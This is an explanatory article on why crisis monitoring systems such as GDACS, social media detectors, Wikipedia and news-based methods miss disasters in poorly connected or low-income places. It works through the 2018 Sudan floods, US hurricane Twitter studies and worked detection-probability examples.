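# Uneven data coverage and the crises that AI monitoring systems miss

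## How does a crisis become visible to a monitoring system?

Crisis monitoring systems gather signs of floods, earthquakes, epidemics, famines and armed attacks from around the world and send warnings to governments, aid agencies and the public. Some of those signs come from instruments such as seismometers, river gauges and satellites. Much of the rest comes from people, through news reports, social media posts, official bulletins, and databases that researchers compile from these. Software, increasingly AI, processes a growing share of this material. It can detect only crises that appear in the sources it processes, and crises appear there less often when they affect people who are offline, speak a language that software handles badly, or live far from any reporter. Here, coverage means the share of real crises in a place or group that a data source contains. A blind spot is a population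 whose crises a system misses, or finds late, more often than comparable crises elsewhere.

Heavy rain began in Sudan in mid-July 2018, and by 16 August floods had killed at least 23 people and affected more than 70,000. Three disaster databases list the event, but when Lorini, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2020) searched a May 2019 copy of English Wikipedia for it in *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia*, they found no match. Their software looked for sentences about flooding that also gave the right country and dates, so they note that Wikipedia may have had no article on the floods or may have described them too imprecisely for the software to recognise. A flood monitor built on the same method would have missed the floods in either case.

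Crisis informatics is the study of how people and organisations produce, share and use information in emergencies, and what computers can do with it. One of its central tasks is event detection, which means using a stream of data to identify that a crisis has occurred, along with its type, place and time. Much of the work relies on Twitter (now X), which was the dominant source in the 250 studies from 2010 to 2023 that Gopal, Prabha and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards*. They attribute this to how easily researchers could download its posts, but "Twitter" was also the only platform name among their search terms, which must have inflated the result somewhat.

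### The main systems and what they take in

- GDACS, the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System, is a joint service of the European Commission and the United Nations. It gives natural disasters a green, orange or red level according to how likely they are to need international aid. Governments, aid organisations and the EU's emergency centre use it, and GDACS counts 33,000 people registered for its alerts. It takes in seismic and weather data, and for floods mainly written reports.
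- EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, is a historical record that researchers and disaster agencies use to compare countries and years. Its staff draw on UN agencies, governments, the Red Cross, insurers and the press. A disaster enters if it has killed ten people, affected a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help.
- ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) employs researchers who read news, reports from local partner organisations and selected social media accounts, and who log each battle, attack or protest with its date and place. Aid agencies, governments, journalists and academics use the result.
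- GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, covers similar ground without human coders. Software reads online news in many languages and turns it into records of who did what to whom, mostly for researchers and forecasters.
- The World Health Organization's outbreak monitoring combines official notifications from governments with automated scanning of news sites, social media and official web pages. WHO staff and national health agencies use it to decide which rumours of disease to check.
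- Google's Flood Hub publishes river-flood forecasts up to a week ahead, for residents, governments and aid organisations. Its AI models work from weather forecasts, satellite data and past river-gauge readings, so a forecast needs no witness.

The other two databases that list the Sudan floods are FloodList, a news service run by a small team with EU funding, and the archive of the Dartmouth Flood Observatory (DFO), which combines news and government reports with instruments and satellite images. The three databases are not three independent confirmations. The observatory's entry, DFO Flood Observatory's *FloodReport:Report-004668*, gives 23 deaths and names FloodList as its source. The Associated Press (2018) had already reported that figure on 13 August, along with other figures from the Red Crescent. The Red Cross's final report, which ReliefWeb carries as *Sudan*, traces it to assessments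 by the Sudanese Red Crescent. GDACS also uses FloodList as its main automatic source on floods, so a flood that FloodList's team overlooks can be missing from several systems.

### One flood, stage by stage

El Nuhud, a town in Sudan's West Kordofan state, flooded on the night of 23 July 2018. The flood shows what has to go right before a monitoring system can register a crisis.

Somebody has to witness the event. El Nuhud is a populated town, so its flood had witnesses. *Floods in El Nuhud, West Kordofan* (2018), a briefing by the humanitarian analysis group ACAPS, puts the number of people affected there at over 23,000. But on 17 August, more than three weeks after the flood, ACAPS still could not tell whether other towns were in an equally bad state.

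The witness must then be able and willing to pass the news on. Castillo's *Big Crisis Data* (2016) lists what a social media post about a crisis requires: a person willing and able to write it, a device and a network connection. To appear on a map, the post also needs a phone that attaches its location and an owner who allows this. Each requirement excludes some people, and a disaster can make several impossible to meet at once. In El Nuhud, the flood brought down power lines. Rich cities are vulnerable too, and during a 2011 blackout in San Diego only about 35% of mobile users kept any internet access, according to a study that Castillo cites. People may also be unwilling to post, above all in armed conflict, where a post can make its writer a target.

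Next, the account has to appear somewhere the system collects from. On the afternoon of 25 July, two days after the flood, the Sudanese news outlet Radio Dabanga published an English report on its website, *Sudan* (2018), with testimony from a resident, a damage count from the state's civil defence director and a video. A program that gathers web news could have picked up this report, but not the fuller assessment that several agencies completed in the town on 2 August, because the assessment was not online when ACAPS wrote its briefing.

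The software then has to identify the places and damage figures in the reports it has collected. Radio Dabanga's article spells the town's name both En Nahud and El Nahud, ACAPS writes El Nuhud, and the Red Cross report has Elnohoud. A program that compares names letter by letter would treat these as four places. Small towns can be hard to locate even when every source uses the same spelling. Lorini and colleagues' software correctly placed Greenwich and Woolwich in the United Kingdom, but it could not match the flooded town of Poldokhtar, in Lorestan Province, to any country, and the researchers discarded sentences that had no country match. Damage figures also vary between sources. Radio Dabanga's first report lists 2,500 houses as damaged, while ACAPS lists over 2,500 as destroyed and more than 1,500 as partly damaged. ACAPS warns that reports on the flood mix up "damaged" and "destroyed".

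The last step is the alert threshold. The user manual *Multi-hazard Early Warning System* (Masante, Barantiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for GDACS. A flood reaches orange, the middle level, with more than 100 deaths or 80,000 displaced people, and red with more than 1,000 deaths or 800,000 displaced. People who stay in a ruined house without clean water do not count towards either figure. The whole Sudanese flood season up to the end of August 2018 caused 23 deaths and, by one estimate, displaced somewhat more than 50,000 people. On these numbers it would fall short of orange, and El Nuhud alone would fall far short. An expert can still raise the level, and any international humanitarian activation automatically lifts a flood to orange. Social media detectors can have similar thresholds. Castillo describes an earthquake detector for Australia and New Zealand that required at least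 three tweets before it raised an alarm. The rule cut false alarms, but it also meant the detector would miss an earthquake anywhere with fewer than three people tweeting.

GDACS can assess earthquakes without most of this chain. It computes their likely impact from population data and maps of ground shaking, which become available on average about 24 minutes after the shock. It has no such method in routine use for floods, and the written reports remain its main source on deaths and displacement.

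### How small gaps multiply

The chain translates directly into a formula. Let W stand for "someone witnesses the event", C for "the witness communicates it", S for "the account appears where the system collects", U for "the software understands it" and A for "it passes the alert threshold". Then:

P(detection) = P(W) × P(C | W) × P(S | W, C) × P(U | W, C, S) × P(A | W, C, S, U)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that an event passes one stage, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

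If someone witnesses a crisis, its detection depends on the remaining four stages. To use invented numbers, each stage might succeed nine times in ten in a well-connected district, so the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. In a poorly connected district, each might succeed six times in ten, so the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13. A crisis is therefore about five times as likely to be detected in the first district, although each stage is only one and a half times as likely to succeed there.

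The same arithmetic limits what better software can achieve. Suppose an AI model processes every report from the poorly connected district correctly, raising one of the four factors from 0.6 to 1. The probability of detecting an event there rises from 0.13 to 0.22. The system still misses nearly four in five events because the reports never reach the model or don't pass the threshold afterwards.

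The stages tend to fail together. A village without a mobile signal is also more likely to be far from a newsroom and to speak a language with little digital text. Multiplying national average success rates therefore gives the wrong detection rate. If half of a country's crises happen in each of the two districts above, the average success rate per stage is 0.75, and raising that to the fourth power suggests that the system finds 32% of them. It actually finds 39%. Neither figure shows that about seven in ten of the missed crises are in the poorly connected district.

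A crisis usually has more than one witness. If five people send reports, each with an independent 0.13 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵, or about 0.50. If each report has a 0.66 chance, it is above 0.99. More witnesses make a crisis more likely to be reported, which is one reason disasters in cities are hard to overlook. But this calculation holds only if the reports succeed or fail independently, and a fallen power line can block every report from a town at once.

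### Recall, precision and false alarms

Evaluators measure how well a system performs by comparing its alerts with a reference catalogue, a list of events they treat as the truth, although such lists also have gaps. The table below uses invented data for 1,000 district-weeks. A district-week is one district observed for one week.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, well-connected district | 22 | 3 | 25 |
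| Crisis, poorly connected district | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| No crisis | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of events in the catalogue that the system finds (30 of 50, or 60%). Some studies call it the hit rate or sensitivity. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that are correct (30 of 40, or 75%). The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a crisis in which the system raises an alert (10 of 950, or about 1%). Because crises are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that a quarter of all alerts are false.

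Recall is 88% in the well-connected districts and 32% in the others, a gap that the overall figure does not show. Precision does not show it either, because it depends only on alerts, and the 17 missed crises produced none. People who work with a system every day see its false alarms and complain about them, but they have no comparable way of noticing the crises it misses.

The precision and recall of real detectors depend heavily on the catalogue they are checked against. Castillo describes a system that watched Twitter for the word "earthquake" and related terms for five months. It raised 48 alerts, of which 46 were genuine, while the catalogue from seismic instruments listed 5,175 earthquakes. Precision was therefore 96% and recall below 1%, but most of the earthquakes it missed were too weak for anyone to feel, so they were not crises. The Australian and New Zealand detector caught 17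 of 21 earthquakes in a year, a recall of 81%, and 17 of its 31 alarms were correct. Castillo gives 55% as its share of false alarms, but by these counts 55% is the precision and 45% of the alarms were false. That 45% is still not a false-alarm rate as the table uses the term, because that rate requires a count of all the occasions when nothing happened, which studies of social media seldom have.

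### Missed, late, or recorded and ignored

Recording detection as a simple yes or no also groups together failures that need different remedies. A missed event never appears in the system, as with the Sudanese floods in the Wikipedia search. A late one appears after the information would have been most useful. The DFO's entry dates the start of the floods to 1 August, nine days after the water ran through El Nuhud and a week after Radio Dabanga's report. The scale of the floods took even longer to emerge. The bulletins collected on ReliefWeb's page *Sudan* (2018) put the number of people affected at 45,000 on 13 August, 142,000 on 19 August and over 200,000 by early November. New flooding accounts for part of that rise and slow counting probably accounts for part, but the two can't be separated using the bulletins.

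Other events are reported promptly and still bring too little help. Four days after the flood in El Nuhud, Radio Dabanga's *West Kordofan floods leave hundreds of families destitute* quoted a resident who said more than 1,000 families were still in the open and who asked for tents, plastic sheets and food. Some aid arrived in the following weeks, but ACAPS judged the response insufficient, with at least 4,000 people in the town still in need on 13 August. By then, West Kordofan's civil defence, a news outlet and the Red Crescent all knew about the flood. A more sensitive detector would have added nothing to what they knew, but it might have been the only way for anyone to learn about a flooded village that no reporter had called.

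## Who is missing from social media during a disaster?

People with a phone can report a flood on social media even if no reporter has called their village, but many people can't, including those who have no internet. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and about 2 billion do not. The share of people who use the internet, known as internet penetration, differs between men and women and between town and country, but far more between rich and poor countries.

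| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |

Three of these gaps disadvantage a rural woman in a low-income country, so her chance of being online is probably below 32%.

Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network. ITU estimates that 97% of people can get at least a 3G signal, and those who can't make up at most about an eighth of the people who are offline. Most of the others probably lack a device, money or skills. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and a mobile broadband subscription carries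 about a sixth as much data as one in a rich country, which leaves less room for photos and videos of damage.

### From being online to being counted

A monitoring system still misses people with an internet connection unless they post publicly on the platform it monitors, with a location that software can use.

A monitoring system's choice of platform can exclude more people than the lack of a connection does. After Hurricanes Harvey, Florence and Michael struck the United States in 2017 and 2018, researchers surveyed 2,354 households that stayed through the storms. About two-thirds had used social media during the disaster, but only 183 (8%) named Twitter, compared with 907 for Facebook and 223 for Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In the area that Michael hit, 15 of 706 households named Twitter, so a system that monitored only Twitter could have collected posts directly from about one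 household in 47 there.

Who is missing depends on the platform. In the same survey, Twitter use differed between urban and rural households but not detectably by income, while Nextdoor use differed strongly by income. The survey probably overstates how much the whole population used these platforms, because respondents filled it in online and 78% of the households had a member with a university degree.

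Many people who use a platform never post anything that a monitor could collect. The surveyed households often used social media to look for information rather than to share it. Vulnerable groups were less likely to share, except for households with a chronically ill member. Posts may also be hidden from outsiders, as on Nextdoor, which connects users to others near their verified address.

Requiring a location excludes still more posts. In *Mind the Gaps*, Samuels (2020) counted only original tweets with a location attached and ignored the home towns in users' profiles. On ordinary days this left about eight tweets per 1,000 residents in Houston and fewer than two in Biloxi, Mississippi. Software can also look for place names in the text, but Gopal and colleagues note that users sometimes name places that don't exist. Attached locations can also be false, and Samuels found so many tweets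 falsely placed in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria that she dropped the island from her analysis. The storm had almost completely destroyed the island's power and communications, so the study left out the place where a lack of tweets was most important to examine.

### How a burst alarm treats two towns

Many detectors raise an alarm when they detect a burst, a sudden jump in the number of posts about an event or from a place. Suppose the same flood strikes two towns of 100,000 people equally hard. In each town, one in every 1,000 people who are online posts about it once, and the system raises an alarm at 50 posts. In the first town 90% of people are online, so they send 90 posts and the alarm goes off. In the second town only 20% are online, so they send 20 posts, and the operator's map shows the town as if it had no flood.

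People online in the second town would have to post at two and a half times the assumed rate to set off the alarm. The first town's 90 posts are more than enough, but a power cut that took half its users offline would reduce them to 45, which is too few.

Filters for irrelevant posts also remove some relevant ones, which brings towns closer to the threshold. Gopal and colleagues describe a test on 1,000 tweets from India, in which researchers used lists of words about elections, music, emotions and markets to filter out tweets with phrases such as "landslide victory". The filters removed around 80% of the irrelevant tweets but also roughly 20% of the relevant ones. At that rate, the first town would still meet the threshold with 72 posts, but a town that sent 60 would drop to 48 and miss it.

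The obvious repair is to compare each place with its own normal volume. Samuels does this with a standard score:

δ = (a − μ) / σ

Here, a is the number of tweets from an area in a given period, μ is the area's average in comparable periods before the storm, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number normally varies. Tweeting in the cities she studied rose by 40–70% at weekends, so she used six weeks of data and calculated separate averages for weekdays and weekends and for three parts of the day.

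Suppose that on an ordinary day one in 10,000 people online posts something the detector counts. The first town then averages 9 posts and the second averages 2. If posts arrive at random, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, which is 3 for the first town and about 1.4 for the second. The flood raises the first town's score to (90 − 9)/3 = 27 and the second's to (20 − 2)/1.4, or about 13. An alarm set at a score of 5 goes off in both towns, so the repair works for towns of this size.

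It doesn't work for a village of 1,000 people with 20% online. The village averages 0.02 posts a day, or one every 50 days. In an equally bad flood it would average 0.2, so about four times in five nobody would post. A single post would score about 7 and set off the alarm, whether or not there was a flood. Across 1,000 such villages, there would be about 20 false alarms a day. The operator would soon require a minimum number of posts, much like the three-tweet minimum in the earthquake detector for Australia and New Zealand, and the system would miss the village again.

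A baseline of normal posting corrects for how much a place posts, but not for who posts. If a flood hits only a district where nobody is online, the town's total number of posts may barely change. Some places have no baseline. Samuels began with about 10,000 hexagons of 10 square kilometres each. Removing those without tweets and excluding Puerto Rico left nearly 7,000.

### Who fell silent in the US hurricanes

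Most of the hurricane studies count tweets by area and compare the counts with census data, so they show which neighbourhoods produced few tweets but can only suggest which people weren't posting. *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey* links disaster-related tweeting to better social and geographical conditions at the county level. This pattern could reflect who used Twitter before the storm.

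Samuels and Taylor (2019), in *Applied Methodology for Identifying Hurricane-Induced Social Media Signal Changes in Vulnerable Populations*, looked for changes from normal Twitter activity within greater Houston when Hurricane Harvey hit. They collected tweets with locations for 3–17 August 2017, before Harvey threatened, and for 24 August to 1 September, during and after the storm. They divided the city into hexagons and kept those where people had tweeted before the storm and where FEMA, the US disaster agency, had rated at least one building as destroyed. For each hexagon they estimated how many residents belonged to vulnerable groups, such as people over 65, disabled people and people without a vehicle.

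Among these badly damaged areas, those with more vulnerable residents tended to have less tweeting, relative to normal, than the others. Samuels and Taylor measured this link with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Every statistically significant correlation between a vulnerable group and the change in tweeting was negative. The link was most consistent for people without vehicles, disabled people and people over 65. The link was strongest three to five days after the heaviest rain, but the correlation was still only around −0.28, so there were many exceptions.

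This result may partly reflect population density, because Samuels and Taylor used the number of vulnerable people in each hexagon, not their share of the population, so a crowded neighbourhood scores high on nearly every kind of vulnerability. They also tested many groups, days and hexagon sizes, which produces some significant results by chance, although chance alone would be unlikely to make all of them negative. The people who stopped tweeting may also have been neighbours of the elderly residents rather than the elderly residents themselves.

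The tweets can't show why people stopped posting. Some may have left, lost power or had more urgent things to do. Samuels and Taylor think evacuation is a less likely explanation, because people with disabilities or without cars find it hard to leave, and the evacuation notice for the Houston area came late and covered only a few counties. They also point out that people on low incomes often depend on free Wi-Fi at work or in cafés, which close in a storm.

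In a later analysis of Houston, Samuels found that vulnerability contributed heavily to a loss of tweets during Harvey, an effect she did not see in normal conditions before the storm. If that holds elsewhere, a monitoring agency can't correct for the gap by surveying who uses Twitter in an ordinary month, because part of the gap appears only during a disaster.

Social media posts can be missing from the areas that suffer the worst harm. Samuels and Taylor cite an earlier study of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, that found half of the deaths occurred in an area without Twitter activity. In her dissertation, Samuels describes the same area as relatively silent, so it may have had some activity.

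*Investigation of social media representation bias in disasters* (2022) examines the representation of ethnic groups in posts about US public transport during COVID-19. White people were over-represented throughout the period, Asian people slightly so, and Black and Hispanic people were under-represented. The size of the bias varied between California, New York, Texas and Florida, so a correction calculated in one state may not fit another. Unlike COVID-19, a hurricane can cut power and phone service, which could widen these gaps or change which groups are over- or under-represented.

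### Can silence itself be a signal?

If damage stops people from posting, a fall in posting might reveal damage. Samuels tested this idea on about 1.1 million tweets from nine cities in the paths of Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate in 2017. She ranked hexagons by their raw score δ, with the largest increases first, as in a burst detector. She then ranked them again by the size of the change, so that a large fall counted as much as a large rise. She compared both rankings with the worst damage that FEMA had recorded in each hexagon.

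The table gives her rank correlations for the day of landfall, except in Houston and Beaumont, where it uses 27 August, the day of Harvey's second and more destructive landfall. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| City | Damage and raw change | Damage and size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Beaumont | −0.07* | 0.25 |
| Florida Keys | −0.31 | 0.32 |
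| Miami | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Fort Myers | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Tampa | −0.04* | −0.02* |
| Jacksonville | 0.06* | 0.04* |
| Biloxi | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Mobile | −0.08* | 0.16 |

In the Florida Keys, Miami, Fort Myers and Biloxi, the raw correlation between damage and the change in tweeting was negative, so more heavily damaged areas tended to have larger falls or smaller rises in tweeting. A burst detector would have tended to steer responders towards the less damaged areas. Houston was the only city with a significant positive correlation, and it was tiny.

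Samuels concludes that a measure should count falls as well as rises. Her results support this over detecting only bursts. But in the four places with negative correlations, ranking the largest falls first would have worked about as well. Outside Beaumont and the Florida Keys, every correlation is below 0.2 in size, too weak for a rescue team to use in choosing which neighbourhood to visit.

Population could also produce part of the correlation. An area with more people has more buildings, so its worst-damaged building is likely to have a higher rating. It also usually has more tweets, so its count can fall further. Tweeting can't fall below zero, so the lowest score an area can get is −μ/σ. In the earlier example, complete silence would give the first town a score of −3, the second −1.4 and the village −0.14. The village is silent on 49 days out of 50, so its score would be the same as on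 most other days. In Samuels's data, the scores run from −2.7 to 81.2, so even ranking areas by the size of the change in either direction puts the largest increases at the top.

Posting can also fall for reasons other than damage. More than six million people evacuated before Irma, and an evacuated neighbourhood produces few tweets whether or not its houses are standing. Other causes include the end of a holiday, a platform failure, or a government internet shutdown. A sudden drop is therefore better used as a reason to call someone in the area than as an estimate of damage. This signal works only where people normally post a lot, and those places were already the most likely to be noticed.

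### Where researchers have looked

These findings come overwhelmingly from one country, and so does much of the wider research. Of the 250 studies that Gopal and colleagues reviewed, 154 examined a particular place, most often in North America. Sixty of the 154 dealt with hurricanes, and around 60% of those hurricanes were North American. Hurricane Sandy was the most studied disaster, which the reviewers attribute to the large volume of social media activity around it. Researchers choose events with plenty of posts, so they know least about disasters that produced few.

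Language also limits coverage. Only 15 of the 250 studies, or 6%, used posts in a regional language suited to the place they examined. The reviewers searched only for publications in English, so they will have missed Chinese-language research on Weibo, China's Twitter-like platform.

About 95% of the studies relied on Twitter, though the reviewers' search terms explain part of this dominance. When the reviewers repeated the search with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Quora and Weibo in place of Twitter, they found a comparable number of titles, but few of these studies had used data from those platforms. Only seven of the 154 case studies tested early-warning methods, so there is little evidence on whether a detector would have raised the alarm in time.

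### What monitors can still collect

Most of this research depended on free Twitter data. Samuels, for example, collected tweets in real time through Twitter's public interface. In 2023 Twitter began charging for large-scale collection, so a university group or small aid organisation that once ran a detector at almost no cost now has to pay for the feed. The cost is a particular problem for methods that compare the number of posts from a place with the normal number, because they have to collect posts during quiet weeks too.

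Facebook and Instagram also became harder to monitor when their owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Journalists and researchers had used the free tool to follow public posts and see which ones were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is for academic and non-profit researchers, who have to apply for access. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, but only for research into risks within the EU, so it seems of little help to someone building a flood alarm for Sudan.

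Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design, has let anyone collect its public posts. Switching a detector from Twitter to Bluesky means drawing on a different and much smaller group of users, so its operators must work out the blind spots again. They can't assume the hurricane results still apply, because those results describe who used Twitter in 2017 and who lost access to it during those storms.

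### The case for listening anyway

Social media can be useful without covering everyone, as long as it adds something to what gauges, reporters and emergency lines provide, as it did during Hurricane Harvey. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) describes victims turning to it when they could not get through to overloaded 911 lines. According to *How do people describe locations during a natural disaster* (2020), Harvey was probably the first major disaster in which people used social media at least as much as some traditional means of communication. The same paper cites a survey in which about 76% of respondents rated Twitter as very or extremely useful for seeking help, although some didn't know whether volunteers had received their requests or when help would come.

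People who can't post may also become visible through someone who can. PreventionWeb's *Social media mobile phone data in disaster management* describes how a man in Florida tweeted a picture of elderly people in a nursing home flooded by Hurricane Harvey. The residents needed only a link to someone with an account. However, a detector that relied on the sender's location would have wrongly placed the emergency in Florida, and one that counted posts would have recorded a single tweet.

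People in the second town in the example sent 20 posts, and anyone who read them would know about the flood, but the system discarded them because they fell below its fixed threshold. In a district with no river gauge and no reporter, one credible post may be the only report, so a system that checks individual posts can find crises that a system that only counts them can't.

Officials who use social media posts as an additional source of alarms can help a connected town without harming a village that sends none. But if they use the number of posts to decide where help goes first, the village may end up worse off than if they had ignored social media. Samuels warns that allocating help this way would direct resources to the least vulnerable people.

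Ordinary phones could reach some of the people whom social media misses, since more people in low-income countries own a mobile phone than use the internet. PreventionWeb describes a flood-warning system in Cambodia that covers more than 200,000 households and sends recorded voice messages because many people in the area have trouble reading. The system only sends warnings, but officials with a similar list of phone numbers could also call people in a district where reports have stopped and ask what is happening.

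## Which disasters do the news and Wikipedia leave out?

A monitoring system may still detect a disaster in a village where nobody posts on social media if a reporter writes about it. Some researchers have proposed Wikipedia as another source, because its editors often write about a disaster while it is still happening. Both sources depend on somebody deciding that an event deserves an article. Researchers compare their coverage with reference catalogues of disasters to find out which events are missing.

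### Floods in English Wikipedia

Lorini and colleagues, who failed to find the 2018 Sudan floods in Wikipedia, studied floods worldwide from February 2016 to May 2019. They collected 2,295 flood records from FloodList, EM-DAT and the Dartmouth Flood Observatory. The databases often gave different dates for the same flood, so the researchers merged records from the same country that overlapped in time, which left 1,102 floods. Their reference catalogue contains only the floods listed in at least two of the databases.

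They then searched English Wikipedia for sentences containing words such as "flooded" or "inundation". A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, removed sentences that were probably not about a flood. A flood counted as found if at least one remaining sentence named its country and gave a date between the start of the flood and five days after its end. The table shows the hit rate for each group.

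| Group | Floods | Found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP per person** | | | |
| Under $812 | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| $812 to $2,218 | 87 | 29 | 33% |
| $2,218 to $5,484 | 113 | 32 | 28% |
| $5,484 to $9,200 | 69 | 14 | 20% |
| $9,200 to $44,714 | 165 | 45 | 27% |
| $44,714 and over | 69 | 47 | 68% |
| **Continent** | | | |
| North America | 106 | 52 | 49% |
| Asia | 194 | 73 | 38% |
| Oceania | 27 | 8 | 30% |
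| Africa | 96 | 21 | 22% |
| Europe | 85 | 18 | 21% |
| South America | 57 | 6 | 11% |

Lorini and colleagues conclude that English Wikipedia favours rich, English-speaking countries. The top and bottom income groups fit this conclusion, but coverage doesn't rise steadily with income across the four groups between them, and the second-poorest group is covered better than the next three. Bayer (2020) pointed out this inconsistency in *Wikipedia's flood biases*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper.

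Much of the pattern comes from the United States, which had 36 of the floods, more than any other country, and a hit rate of 86% (31 floods found). Without it, the richest group's rate falls from 68% to 48%, and North America's from 49% to 30%. This is strong evidence that the United States gets unusually good coverage. The evidence that poor countries do worse than middle-income ones is weak, because the poorest group contains so few floods that its underlying rate could be anywhere between about 11% and 33%, and may not differ from the middle groups' rates at all.

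Europe doesn't fit the conclusion well either, since its floods were no more likely to appear than Africa's. Language may be part of the reason, because editors may have described European floods in other editions of Wikipedia. Countries where at least 80% of people speak English had a hit rate of 58%, compared with about 28% where fewer than 40% do. But without the United States, that 58% falls to about 39%, roughly the rate for countries where 40–80% of people speak English. Australia also did worse than some countries where English isn't the main language, and the United Kingdom had only the 16th-highest hit rate, while China reached 64%.

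The hit rate rose with the death toll, from 19% for floods that killed nobody to 31% for those with one to nine deaths, 39% for 10 to 99, and 74% for at least 100. If European floods tend to kill fewer people, this could help explain Europe's low rate. The table may also understate the disadvantage of poor countries, whose floods probably kill more people and should therefore appear more often. The researchers didn't compare floods with similar death tolls across income groups, so their figures can't show whether either is true.

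### How much of the gap comes from the software?

Lorini and colleagues checked three months of results by hand. Depending on the month, 67–89% of the matched sentences described a flood in the catalogue, and the software found only 15–35% of the catalogue's floods (15 of 64 in total). The researchers call this second figure recall, but some of the missing floods may not be in Wikipedia, so it doesn't measure how well the software finds the floods that Wikipedia covers.

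A looser rule that compared months instead of days gives some idea of how often the software missed floods that Wikipedia mentioned. For June 2018, it raised the number of floods found from 9 to 15 out of 26. If the extra matches are correct, Wikipedia mentioned at least 15 of the floods, and the stricter rule found only 60% of those 15. Some of the extra matches may be wrong, because precision fell from 89% to 53% under the looser rule.

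If June 2018 was typical, the software must have worked better for rich countries, and some of the gap in the table comes from the software. If the stricter rule had recognised 60% of the floods in Wikipedia everywhere, the poorest group's 20% would mean that Wikipedia covered 33% of its floods, but the richest group's 68% would mean that it covered 113%, which is impossible. Lorini and colleagues note that the place-name tools they used may have learned from more data about some countries than others.

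The software is also more likely to find a disaster that is described in many sentences, because a single match was enough to count as a hit. Hurricane Irma produced 43 matching sentences, 40 of them about the United States. Merging records by country also favors large countries. One record for India or the United States may combine several floods that happened at about the same time, and a sentence about any of them counts as a hit. The hit rate was 40% for the most populous quarter of countries and 13–14% for the two least populous quarters.

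The catalogue also has problems. The text gives its size as 458 floods, but most of the results tables add up to between 544 and 565, and the table on English speakers adds up to 351. The study doesn't explain the differences. More importantly, the hit rates cover only floods recorded in at least one database. A flood missing from all of them doesn't lower a country's rate, so where the databases have gaps, true coverage is probably lower than the rates in the table.

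Wikipedia can do little to fill gaps in the news, because its rules require editors to cite outside sources. In the sentences that matched floods, the most cited websites were indiatimes.com, an Indian news site, with 20 references, and weather.com, with 19. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, had 15. Editors cited FloodList only four times, although it recorded more of the floods than either of the other databases.

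Bayer questions whether editors do anything wrong when they focus on disasters likely to affect their readers, and criticises the researchers for studying only the English edition. These points are a fair defence of Wikipedia as an encyclopedia, but they don't help a global flood monitor that uses only the English edition.

### Attention after an article exists

In *Poor attention*, Ruprechter, Burghardt and Helic (2023) compared the English, Spanish, German and Italian editions of Wikipedia. They collected 17,490 articles about events from 2016 to 2020 and counted how often people viewed and edited each one in the week after the event. In the English edition, 68% of the articles were about events in high-income countries and 2% were about events in low-income ones.

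Those percentages don't measure how many disasters Wikipedia misses, because the researchers included only events that already had an article. They also partly reflect where tournaments take place, since over half of the English articles were about sport. A country's income made little difference to how often the English articles reached a minimal readership. About 85% of those on high-income countries had more than ten views in the first week, compared with 80% of those on low-income countries. The gap was much wider among the Italian articles, at 59% and 38%.

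Ruprechter and colleagues found that among disasters, including shootings and terrorist attacks, Wikipedia articles drew more views when more people had died, and each death added more views in richer countries. They give the example of two attacks on 2 November 2020, one at Kabul University and one in Vienna. The Kabul attack killed more people, but the English article on the Vienna attack drew far more views and edits. By 2022, 35 language editions had an article on the Vienna attack and 26 had one on the Kabul attack.

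Across all types of event, however, among articles that had attracted any attention, those about lower-income countries got slightly more views in a model of view counts. The researchers suggest that this is because only the most prominent events in poor countries attract any attention. Average views per existing article can therefore overstate how much attention a neglected country gets.

### Matching 470 events to 42 million news articles

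News is harder to check than Wikipedia because thousands of outlets may describe the same event in different words and languages. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FAME for checking news coverage. The researchers searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for 188 natural disasters and 282 attacks from the first half of 2020, which they took from EM-DAT, the US Geological Survey's earthquake list and the Global Terrorism Database.

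FAME describes each event by its type, country and starting date, for example a storm in India on 20 May 2020. It then finds articles in two steps:

1. A keyword search selects articles from within seven days of the starting date that contain a word for the type of event and a word for the place. The place words include the country's name, its provinces and its larger cities.
2. A large language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, receives the headline and first three sentences of each article, along with a question such as whether the text discusses a recent storm in India. FAME keeps the article if the answer is yes.

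The keyword search made the task manageable by reducing 31 million English articles to 82,268. The language model then narrowed these to 18,658. Across all three languages, FAME linked 27,441 articles to events.

When human annotators checked a sample, FAME's average precision in English was 93% and its recall 95%, and the results for Spanish and French were similar. But the annotators looked only at articles that had passed the keyword search, so articles the search had missed couldn't count against recall. The sample also included only events with at least 30 candidate articles and at least five that the language model had accepted. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well FAME finds the only two or three articles on an obscure flood, which is the case that matters most for blind spots.

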